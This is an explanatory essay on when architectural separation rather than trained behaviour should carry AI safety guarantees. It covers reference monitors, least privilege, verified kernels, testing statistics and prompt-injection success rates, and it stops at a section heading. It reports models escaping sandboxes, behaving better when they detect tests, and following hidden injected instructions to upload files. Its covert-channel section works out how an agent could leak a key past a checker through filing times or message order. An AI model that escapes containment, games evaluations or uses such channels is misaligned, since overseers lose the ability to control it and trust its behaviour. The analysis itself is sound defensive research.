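# When architectural separation rather than trained behaviour should carry an AI safety guarantee

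## What is an AI safety guarantee, and what can carry one?

Suppose a company gives its support staff an AI assistant and wants to be sure that it never emails customer records to outsiders. The company can instruct the assistant not to do this and rely on it to comply, or it can leave out the email tool so that the assistant has no way of sending anything. On an ordinary day, neither version would send the records. But if a customer's message tricks the assistant, or the assistant misreads its instructions, the version with the email tool might send them. Leaving out the tool prevents this however badly the assistant reasons, but it also prevents the assistant from sending follow-up emails that the staff would want.

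Developers face the same choice when they decide how to protect private conversations, how much of a computer a coding assistant can access, how to guard a model against theft, and what to do about a model's knowledge of weapons.

Such an assistant is built around a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images or commands. The numbers it learned are its weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model or train it further. A tool is ordinary software that the model can use, such as a search engine or an email account. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text into something the model will read, and the model treats that text as an instruction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who asks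 an agent to summarise some papers, one of which contains orders, hidden in white text on a white background, to read sensitive files and send them out. The researcher's request and the hidden orders reach the model in a single stream of text, and an attacker could imitate any mark in that stream that showed where the text came from.

### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee has three parts: a property, the conditions under which it holds, and the grounds for believing that it holds. For the assistant without an email tool, the property is that no customer record leaves the company by email. The conditions are that none of the remaining tools can send email, as a command line with internet access could, and that nobody switches the email tool on. The grounds are the list of tools and the code that reads it, both short enough for an engineer to check. For the assistant with the instruction,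 the property is the same. Its conditions are harder to write down because they amount to something like "on inputs that resemble the ones we tried", and its grounds are a record of tests.

Safety engineers use a similar scheme. The international standard on systems assurance, quoted in workshop slides by NCC Group (2026), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim, and an assurance argument as the reasoning that connects evidence and assumptions to that claim. A safety case is such an argument for a whole system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and complain that much of the work on AI safety cases uses the name without following the method. Too often, in their view, the argument is only that the developer looked for problems before release and found none. An aircraft is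 safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are one piece of evidence among many.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard. They ask for a mathematical specification of acceptable effects, a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, relative to that world model. These correspond fairly well to property, conditions and grounds. The researchers concede that "harm" is not easy to formalise. But a modest property such as "this process cannot open a network connection" comes much closer to meeting the standard than "this assistant is harmless" does, which is a reason to state properties modestly.

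### Structural controls and behavioural commitments

A structural control is a limit on what a system can reach, hold or do that applies however the model behaves. A behavioural commitment is an expectation that a model, or the company running it, will not do something it could do. The expectation may come from training, instructions or a promise. Trained behaviour is a behavioural commitment encoded in the model's weights, such as a learned refusal to explain how to make a poison.

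A safety guarantee rests on architecture rather than trained behaviour if it still holds when the model chooses the worst action available to it, including an attack on the control itself. A settings file that lists forbidden commands fails this test if the agent can edit the file, because the list then works only if the agent chooses to follow it.

Architectural and trained guarantees differ in kind, but either can be strong or weak. A well-trained model may almost never make the bad choice, while a careless engineer may leave a gap in the architectural separation.

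Others draw a similar line. *Parallax* (2026) calls for properties that "hold regardless of the state of the reasoning component", and compares training and prompting to asking people to follow a security policy that the operating system does not enforce. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, distinguishes the model from its environment. Prompts, classifiers and training shape what the agent tends to do, while the environment limits what it can reach. If a password never enters the agent's sandbox (an enclosed area with its own restricted files and network), the agent cannot leak it, whether the attempt stems from an attacker, a careless user or the model's own ingenuity.

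### Cases near the line

Many developers put a classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful text or actions, between the main model and the outside world. Suppose the software runs every output past the classifier and withholds whatever it flags. If the main model cannot switch the classifier off, this structure guarantees that every output is checked, but not that every harmful output is caught, because the main model could phrase harmful text in a way the classifier fails to recognise. Anthropic's classifier for agent actions misses about 17% of overeager actions. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) therefore classes output filters with training, as probabilistic, and reserves the word "architectural" for enforcement in a separate process that the agent cannot reach. Bhattarai and Vu reach the same conclusion about any learned guardian that reads the same stream of text as the model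 it guards, because an attacker can craft text to fool the guardian too.

An approval prompt also has a structural part, the pause, and a behavioural part, the person's judgement. The software will not run a command until a person clicks "allow", whatever the model does. Whether the click means anything depends on that person, whom the model can mislead with a bland description or wear out with requests. Anthropic found that its users approved roughly 93% of permission requests.

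A privacy policy is a promise about what the company will do, so the model's choices hardly matter and the test applies to the company instead. If the provider, or an employee with the right password, chose to do the worst, could they read the conversations? They could if the conversations are in readable form on the provider's servers, and the policy is then a behavioural commitment, however sincere or legally enforceable. Such a commitment can still offer some protection. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a founding text of computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder listed contracts, along with ignorance and barbed wire, among the outside mechanisms that can supply some of the protection a computer does not. Confidential computing tries to replace the promise with a structural protection by processing data inside hardware that should keep even the machine's operator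 out of its memory.

An ability missing from the weights is an unusual case because it passes the test from inside the model. A model that never learned how to culture a dangerous pathogen cannot choose to explain it, whereas one that learned how and then learned to refuse still can. Both safeguards depend on the weights, and the classifier, which is outside the main model, still cannot guarantee that nothing harmful gets through, so being inside or outside the model does not determine whether a safeguard passes. A missing ability passes only if the knowledge is truly absent and not just hard to draw out, nobody trains it back in, and the model has no search tool to look it up.

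### The reference monitor and the trusted base

The idea of a component that enforces rules on an untrusted program is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the hard problem was the malicious user with legitimate access who could write his own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The monitor has to meet three conditions.

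- It must be tamperproof, since an attacker would otherwise begin by disabling it.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson showed how a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program called on a supervisor for input and output, and the supervisor ran mostly with this check suspended. Counting the supervisor as the monitor would make the monitor 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to verify. Testers had broken into the system several times.

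A present-day language model would do worse as a monitor. *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Next Web, argues that a model meets none of Anderson's conditions. Text in a document can override its instructions, it does not reliably control access to its own tools, and nobody can inspect its billions of parameters as an auditor inspects a small program. This is a sound argument against relying on a model to guard itself, but it is not a reason to stop training models to behave well, and the piece itself calls alignment necessary.

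The alternative is an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or blocks an action. In Bhattarai and Vu's design, the model proposes an action from a fixed list, in a fixed format. A checker that contains no language model then applies fixed rules based on who the user is, what the session covers and how the data are labelled, and returns "allow" or "deny". A separate adapter turns the proposal into a real tool call only after an "allow". Persuasive text may change what the model proposes, but it cannot change the rules the checker applies.

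All of this depends on the checker and everything it relies on. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For AI systems it makes sense to define the trusted base more broadly, as all the hardware, software, settings and people that must work correctly for a structural control to hold. Even the assistant with no email tool has a trusted base, which includes the program that gives the model its tools, the file that lists them, and the administrator who can edit that file.

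A sound monitor may not be enough by itself. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues from the Morris Worm, a self-spreading program that struck the early internet in 1988, that a system can satisfy its local correctness assumptions and still fail badly in an open network. Security engineers have since preferred several layers of defence to one.

### Least privilege and inherently safer design

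In Saltzer and Schroeder's classic wording of the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit for possible misuse. A companion rule is that a system should refuse access by default, unless some rule grants it. Mistakes in a list of permissions tend to block legitimate access, which users notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been refused and may go unnoticed for a long time.

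For an agent, the rule favours a list of the tools and addresses that it may use over a list of those that it may not. What the agent is legitimately able to do with its tools and credentials is its granted authority. One way to keep that authority narrow is an access token, an unforgeable credential that names one resource and the permitted uses of it. (Security texts call such a token a "capability", a word with quite another meaning in AI.)

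Chemical engineers went further and asked whether the hazard had to be there at all. In 1974 an explosion at Flixborough in England drew attention to how much hot, flammable liquid some plants held. Three years later Trevor Kletz, of the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which he published as an article in 1978. His later paper *Inherently Safer Plants* makes the same point about Bhopal, where the toxic intermediate that leaked was one of many materials that companies found it convenient, but not essential, to store. The paper also distinguishes inherent safety from protection that works without anyone's help. A material that does not burn avoids the weakness of fire insulation, which needs nobody to switch it on but can fall off or be left off by a maintenance crew.

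Safety engineers turned this preference into a ranking. Dennis Hendershot, in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, ranks inherent measures and passive ones, such as a containing wall, as more robust than active devices, such as sprinklers, and procedures. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the US public health agency's version for workplaces, ranks elimination and substitution first, then engineering controls, then administrative controls and protective equipment. The last two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors, while the others work without much human involvement.

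In AI, never collecting a record counts as elimination, a sandbox counts as an engineering control, and an instruction to the model is roughly an administrative control. The analogy is loose because strangers try to talk models out of the safety rules, which seldom happens to factory workers.

The lower levels are also necessary. In a CEP article, Hendershot recommends all four kinds of measure in any comprehensive programme, and observes that the property that makes a material hazardous is often the one that makes it useful. Gasoline, for example, is useful as fuel because it burns. Similarly, an agent that has to email customers must be able to send email, so people have to rely at least partly on what it chooses to write.

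### Seven failure modes

No single control answers every way in which a guarantee can fail. Seven failure modes cover most of the ground.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Hostile input | A customer's message contains hidden text that orders the assistant to forward the customer list. |
| Honest error or forgotten instruction | Forty steps into a task, an agent loses track of the rule against contacting customers and sends a draft. |
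| Misaligned pursuit of a goal | An agent breaks out of its sandbox because that is the easiest way to finish the task. |
| Retraining of the weights | Someone takes a model with open weights, which anyone may download, run and retrain, and trains its refusals away. |
| A provider's change of mind, compulsion or insider | A court orders a company to hand over conversations that it had promised to keep private. |
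| A flaw or wrong setting in the boundary | A coding agent runs an attacker's script from a project folder before it asks whether the user trusts the folder. |
| Harmful use of granted authority | An agent with permission to email customers sends them a false recall notice. |

The sandbox escape and the premature script both have real counterparts. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it also received reports of three flaws that let its coding agent, Claude Code, execute code before the user had consented to anything.

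A sound structural control stops harm from hostile input, honest error and misaligned pursuit of a goal in the same way, because all three act through what the model chooses. Training has to address them as separate problems. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) distinguishes an agent's competence at its task, its restraint within granted authority and its resistance to adversarial control. It objects that the usual measure, which counts refusals and compliance, ignores restraint. A model could score well by refusing obvious attacks and still delete an account that nobody asked it to touch.

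Structural controls help least against harmful use of granted authority, because the boundary permits the harmful action. Bhattarai and Vu admit that under their own design, a user with permission to send email can still send harmful content.

Some real incidents fall under more than one row of the table. In a case that an outside party reported to Anthropic, Claude followed hidden instructions in a file in a user's folder and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The upload used a permitted path, a connection that the boundary deliberately allows, in this case to Anthropic's own servers. The attack needed both the hostile file and a boundary that checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it.

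## How strong a guarantee can testing give for trained behaviour?

The evidence for trusting trained behaviour comes mostly from tests, so the guarantee is only as strong as what a finite number of tests can establish about how the model will behave in every situation it meets later.

Developers train limits into a model after it has learned to predict text. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind of answer they preferred more probable. With enough training, the model refuses nearly every request for a poison recipe. But it still draws each word from a probability distribution, and the training has made the harmful answer rare without necessarily removing it. The model has a tendency to refuse, whose strength has to be measured and which later retraining can weaken.

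### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a model has an unknown failure rate p and passes all of n tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore put the limit at about 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million such trials, and a model with that failure rate would still fail about ten times a day if it handled ten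 million tasks a day.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, since it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They showed that if a program has run for some period without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should give it even odds of running that long again without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require observing a billion failure-free hours, which would take over 100,000 years.

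Other evidence can reduce the testing time needed, but it has to be very strong. If the target is a million hours without failure and the test lasts a thousand, the observer must more or less believe the system will meet the target before the test begins. Bridge builders can get that kind of confidence by designing for heavier loads than the bridge will carry. Software has no comparable safety margin because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one. A fix may also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so testers have to build up a new failure-free record after each fix. Retraining a model to remove a fault found in testing raises the same difficulty.

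Faster computers have made long tests easier to run. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that because engineers could now simulate very long tests, doubts about the test equipment, and about whatever decides if a run was correct, mattered more. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. For AI agents, three million runs may be feasible, but another model often grades them. If the grader misses half of all failures at random, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, the tests give no bound on that kind.

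### An attacker who tries again

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. An attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail, and can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In its May 2026 account of how it contains its agents, Anthropic reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, but the measured figure was 5–6%. That gap is weak evidence against independence by itself, because "roughly 0.1%" could mean 0.05%, which would give 4.9%. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report released with the model, lists the rate for Opus 4.7 as 6.0% when the model reasoned at length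 before acting and 4.8% when it did not. Anthropic measured these rates on only 19 scenarios and called measurements at such low rates noisy.

Rounding cannot explain some of the other results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an older Anthropic model's results on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark.

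| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Repeated attempts succeed less often than independence predicts because some scenarios are easy to attack and others hard, and further attempts at a hard one add little. In the computer-use tests, in which Opus 5 operated a graphical interface, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. It succeeded in only one, on roughly one attempt in thirteen.

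Clustering lowers the average risk but raises the risk for anyone whose work resembles the weak scenario. It also makes failures correlated across users. An attacker can put a single text on a public web page that thousands of agents will read, and if it works on one agent, it may well work on the rest.

The choice of attacks can matter more than the arithmetic. According to Anthropic, attacks on Opus 4.8 almost never succeeded in the company's earlier browser test. Professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then devised new attacks in more complex web pages. Without additional safeguards, and with the model reasoning at length, these attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 62.8% of 129 scenarios, even though the red-teamers had developed them against Opus 4.7. The earlier result may still have been accurate for the old attacks.

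### Is prompt injection "largely solved"?

When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, wrote that the company had "largely solved the threat of prompt injection in practice". Alderson quoted the remark in a blog post and objected that the accompanying chart showed attackers succeeding 2% of the time within 15 attempts, or about once in 500 attempts. Alderson argued that nobody would call a database vulnerability fixed if the fix worked 99.99% of the time. Chip makers and cryptographers redesigned their products in response to an attack on AES encryption that needed hundreds of millions of measurements.

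Cherny was describing the model together with its safeguards. In a fuller passage in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, the success rate falls to "~0" only when Anthropic combines the model's training with probes and with auto mode in Claude Code. The probes flag suspicious text before the model acts on it, and a classifier then blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic's browser results fit this description. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. With the safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when the model reasoned at length and in 15 when it did not.

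By the rule of three, no successful attacks in 129 scenarios implies that fewer than about 2.3% of scenarios are vulnerable, provided that future scenarios and attacks are like the tested ones. They may differ, because the 129 appear to be the same set that red-teamers had built against Opus 4.7. But Anthropic's tests are harsher than most real attacks in one way, because the automated attackers can optimise against the exact scenario and retry, which real attackers can seldom do without risking detection. Alderson's figure of 500 attempts is an average over scenarios, so an attacker may need far fewer attempts in a weak scenario and may never succeed in a strong one.

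"Largely solved in practice" is a defensible description of an ordinary user's odds against known attacks. It does not meet Alderson's standard that a fix for a known hole must work every time. A safety guarantee that has to hold against a determined attacker needs to meet that standard. Schneier (2026) took a middle position in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, arguing that prevention is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A commenter disputed the claim of general impossibility, pointing out that the paper behind it concerned users who trick a model directly, and that future designs might not read trusted and untrusted text in a single stream.

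### Can a prompt bring back any behaviour that training leaves possible?

The best-known attempt to prove a general limit is *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). It treats a model as a probability distribution over text and scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. Its main theorem has three premises.

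- **Mixture.** The distribution is a weighted sum of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part. The bad part has weight α, which may be tiny but is not zero.
- **Persistence.** The bad part behaves badly on average after every possible prompt. Its expected score never rises above some negative number γ.
- **Distinguishability.** Text from the bad part stays recognisable. However much of it has gone before, each new sentence is on average more probable under the bad part than under the good one, by at least β on a logarithmic scale.

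Before any prompt, the odds of the bad part against the good part are about α to 1. By Bayes' rule, each sentence typical of the bad part that an attacker adds to the prompt multiplies those odds by roughly e^β. If α is one in 65 million, so that log(1/α) is about 18, and β is 6, three sentences bring the odds to about even, and a fourth makes the bad part some 400 times as likely as the good one. A prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences is enough to bring the model's expected score below γ + ε. Because this length depends on α only through its logarithm, the attacker in this example needs about one more sentence if training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer.

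To test this, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta, to be disagreeable, then prompted the original with the copy's text. The original stopped behaving well after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same kind of model before alignment training. From this they conjectured that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

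The mixture premise is a weak assumption, since any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others. The other two premises are stronger, and a real model need not satisfy them. A model that recovered its good behaviour after a run of bad text might contain no part that stays bad after every prompt. A model can give a bad sentence non-zero probability without containing such a part, so the theorem is narrower than its usual summary, that a prompt can elicit any behaviour left possible. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that they had to use a specially trained copy because there is no natural way to extract the true bad part, and they leave the question of whether real models decompose in this way to later work.

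The theorem also concerns only whether a prompt exists, and an attacker still has to find one that fits within the permitted length. It covers only the next sentence, which is enough for an insult but not for stealing a database, which takes many correct steps.

Later results have neither confirmed the theorem nor refuted it. Attackers still get past most models on some test, but their success rates vary widely. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 43.9% of the time against GPT 5.6 Luna. In tests Anthropic reported with Opus 4.8, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Mythos Preview, reasoning at length, and never succeeded. Attacks on the same model succeeded in 14% of the browser scenarios. Training evidently changes how hard it is to find a successful attack, but the 8,000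 failed attacks in the coding scenarios gave little indication of how the model would perform in the browser.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike aircraft software, a model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. If so, a clean record is evidence only of how the model behaves in situations it classifies as tests, and more trials of the same kind will not show how it behaves in others.

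Some evidence suggests that models now behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line at the start of the prompt to say that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line cut the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a nearly fivefold drop from one sentence is hard to attribute to noise.

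Developers can look for signs that a model recognises a test in its internal activity as well as in what it writes. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examine each audit transcript, and a judge score how far awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. In 43% of transcripts the score was high enough to count as shaping a choice, against 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic did not say in which direction those choices changed, or by how much. Anthropic had earlier altered Opus 4.8's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, which had only moderate effects on its behaviour.

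These methods can find things that don't appear in a transcript. In Opus 5, Anthropic detected signs that the model was thinking about how it would be graded without writing this down. In Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found indications that the model was aware that certain reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. In principle, such evidence could supply the strong prior belief that Littlewood and Strigini found missing, since it comes from the mechanism rather than from counting outcomes. For now, the methods work only as detectors. They rely on a judge that can err, and a search that finds no hidden motive does not put a bound on the probability of failure the way 3/n does.

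In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

### How far training carries over

No test set covers everything, so the strength of the guarantee depends largely on whether a model has learned a general disposition or the answers to a particular kind of test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the temptation oneself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training directly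 on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

So good behaviour can transfer a long way, but a better test score does not establish that it has. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), from the same company, is more pessimistic. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

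Even so, training can cover cases that nobody has listed, which a fixed set of permissions cannot do. For Opus 5, Anthropic simulated several social media platforms and told the model to run a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. A version with reduced safety training scored a median of 23.5 out of 32 on the hardest setting, while the fully trained version refused. The task involved tools for creating accounts, writing posts and tracking the response, which an agent doing honest publicity work might also need. Removing those tools would have stopped both kinds of campaign. Something has to judge the purpose of the posts in order to allow only the honest kind.

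## What does a structural guarantee rest on, and what lies outside it?

Every structural guarantee depends on conditions: the trusted base is correct, every path to the harm passes through a check, and the policy matches its writer's intent. If all three are met, the property holds whatever the model does. The model's failure rate is then irrelevant to the guarantee, and repeated attacks do not raise the chance of a breach.

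The conditions may be false, however. The chance that the guarantee fails is at most the sum of the chances that each condition is false, so an engineer who gives each of the three a 1% chance of being false should put the total at no more than 3%. That figure limits the chance that a hole exists, not the share of attacks that succeed. No attack gets through if there is no hole, but an attacker who finds one may be able to use it every time.

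### What a proof of the trusted base covers

Almost every software boundary depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what each program can do with memory and devices. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). At the usual estimate of one to three faults per thousand lines, they contain thousands of faults.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers moved everything they could out of the privileged core. What remains is about 10,000 to 12,000 lines, few enough for a mathematical proof. In 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof that the C code does exactly what its specification says. Further proofs show that the specification can keep one application from altering another's data, disrupting its resources or learning its secrets without authorisation. On some processors, an automatic tool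 also verifies the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification takes about four times the work. This is a strong practical reason to keep an enforcement point small.

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, even in verified configurations. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the unverified code includes about 340 lines of assembly, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the code that manages the processor's caches. The proof also assumes that the hardware matches its formal model, and that no device with direct access to memory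 overwrites the kernel.

One of these assumptions turned out to be false. In the notes for the July release of seL4 (2026), the developers disclosed that a program with enough authority could crash the kernel by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The flaw affected every earlier version on certain 32-bit Arm processors. Verified configurations were affected too, because the proof had taken cache maintenance for granted. Four months earlier, Heiser had written that verification ruled out kernel crashes, which was true only under the assumptions mentioned elsewhere in the same article.

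The July release also fixed a flaw that let a malicious virtual machine and its manager run arbitrary code inside the kernel. The flaw affected only an unverified configuration. A later release, announced in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, fixed more problems outside the proofs, several of which Anthropic had reported. These problems don't refute the proofs, but a company that buys "a verified kernel" needs to know which configuration it is running.

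It also has to set the kernel up correctly. The proof that one component cannot alter another's data assumes that nobody has given the first component write access to that data. If an administrator grants that access by mistake, even a flawless kernel will allow the change.

AI is reducing the work such proofs take. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small operating system kernel, down to the bytes of the compiled program. A proof checker validates the proofs, so nobody has to read them. But the researchers designed the overall plan themselves, and their prompts came to about three times the length of the paper. Their theorems cover properties such as the kernel not crashing, but they do not show that one process cannot leak data to another, which is the guarantee a sandbox most needs. As *Pre-QED* (2026)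 points out, a proof is only as trustworthy as the specification it establishes, and choosing the specification may become the harder part of the work.

### Paths that nobody listed

Even a correct safety check covers only the actions that pass through it. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* objects to designs in which the agent itself calls the check before it acts, because the agent can skip the call. The check therefore has to sit on the only route to the action.

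Finding every route is hard. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program could encode data in the bill for its services, which its owner has to see. It could also open and close a file that the owner's software tries to open, so that "locked" means 1 and "free" means 0. It could even vary how hard it works the computer, and another program could detect the slowdowns. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one that was not intended for communication at all.

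Suppose an agent can read a 128-bit secret key, and its only permitted output is to file each customer's message under one of eight categories. Each choice carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the agent could leak the key in 43 messages to an accomplice who can see the categories. About seven in eight of those messages would be in the wrong category, which somebody might notice. But the agent could instead file every message correctly, so that a checker inspecting the categories would find nothing wrong, and signal through the minute of the hour at which it files each one. The choice of minute carries log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, so 22 messages are enough.

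The company could hold the messages back and release them once an hour. But if the software keeps them in the agent's order, ten messages can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders, so their order can carry almost 22 bits. The software therefore has to sort them too. This is Lampson's own remedy, in which the customer, not the program, determines everything that goes into the channel, and the operating system enforces this, slowing the program down if necessary.

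Since this can take a lot of resources, Lampson suggested limiting how much a channel can carry when the customer can accept some leakage. At 3 bits per message, leaking a one-gigabyte database would take about 2.7 billion messages. The same limit hardly protects a short key, so the company should keep the key out of the agent's reach.

General-purpose systems have not achieved complete confinement. Lampson considered forbidding a confined program to call any other program, but rejected the rule as impractical because it would block even requests to the operating system. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that closing the covert channels seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty". The confidentiality proof for seL4 covers storage inside the kernel but not signals sent through timing. Lampson doubted that anyone would find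 a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. In practice, then, a guarantee that every path is checked covers only the paths the engineers have identified.

### A wrong rule, perfectly enforced

Suppose a company lets its assistant send email only to addresses at its own domain, but one of those addresses is a mailing list that includes outside contractors. If the assistant sends a customer's record to the list, the record leaves the company even though the kernel worked, the checker inspected the message, and the message complied with the rule. The upload to an attacker's account on Anthropic's servers was a real failure of this kind.

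Verification cannot remove this risk. Heiser explains that nobody can prove that a specification has all the properties people expect, because expectations are informal. Engineers can only prove the particular properties they state. The company could prove that "no email goes to an address outside the domain", but it wants to ensure that no record reaches an outsider. That depends on who is on the mailing list and who still works for the company, and both can change after the proof is finished. ElBendary (2026) warns in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* that incomplete, outdated or badly modelled rules can spread errors through a whole system of agents.

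### Harm in what the boundary permits

Some harms would remain even if every rule about access were right. ElBendary separates structural integrity, which fixed code can verify, from semantic safety, which it cannot fully capture. In a system that screens job applications, fixed code can check that an agent used the approved version of the rules, filled in the required fields and had its memory reset between candidates, but not whether the agent judged a candidate appropriately.

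An access boundary specifies which programs may perform which operations on which objects. It can allow a medical assistant to message patients, but it can't ensure that the advice is safe, because "take two tablets" may be good advice for one patient and dangerous for another. Similarly, a coding agent can use the same permission to fix a bug or introduce a subtle one. A proof can extend the guarantee to rule out the bug if somebody has specified exactly what the code should do, but nobody has a comparable specification of good medical advice.

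Persuasion is a special case because it can change the boundary itself. The administrator who sets an agent's permissions is part of the trusted base but, unlike a kernel, can be persuaded by the agent's arguments. An agent without an email tool might write that a customer will lose a refund unless it gets access tonight. If the administrator agrees, the enforcement point will allow the access because an authorised person approved it. Anthropic's users approve nearly every permission request. Most requests are probably reasonable, so a bad one would arrive among many good ones.

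Limiting channel capacity helps here too, because an agent that can only choose among eight categories has very little room to make an argument, though it could still leak a key over time. If the agent needs to write freely, the company can require approval from a second person who has not read the conversation, or impose a delay before any change in permissions. These measures work less well when the agent's job is to advise the people who control its permissions, because they asked for its opinion and have some reason to follow it.

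### Can a filter judge the meaning?

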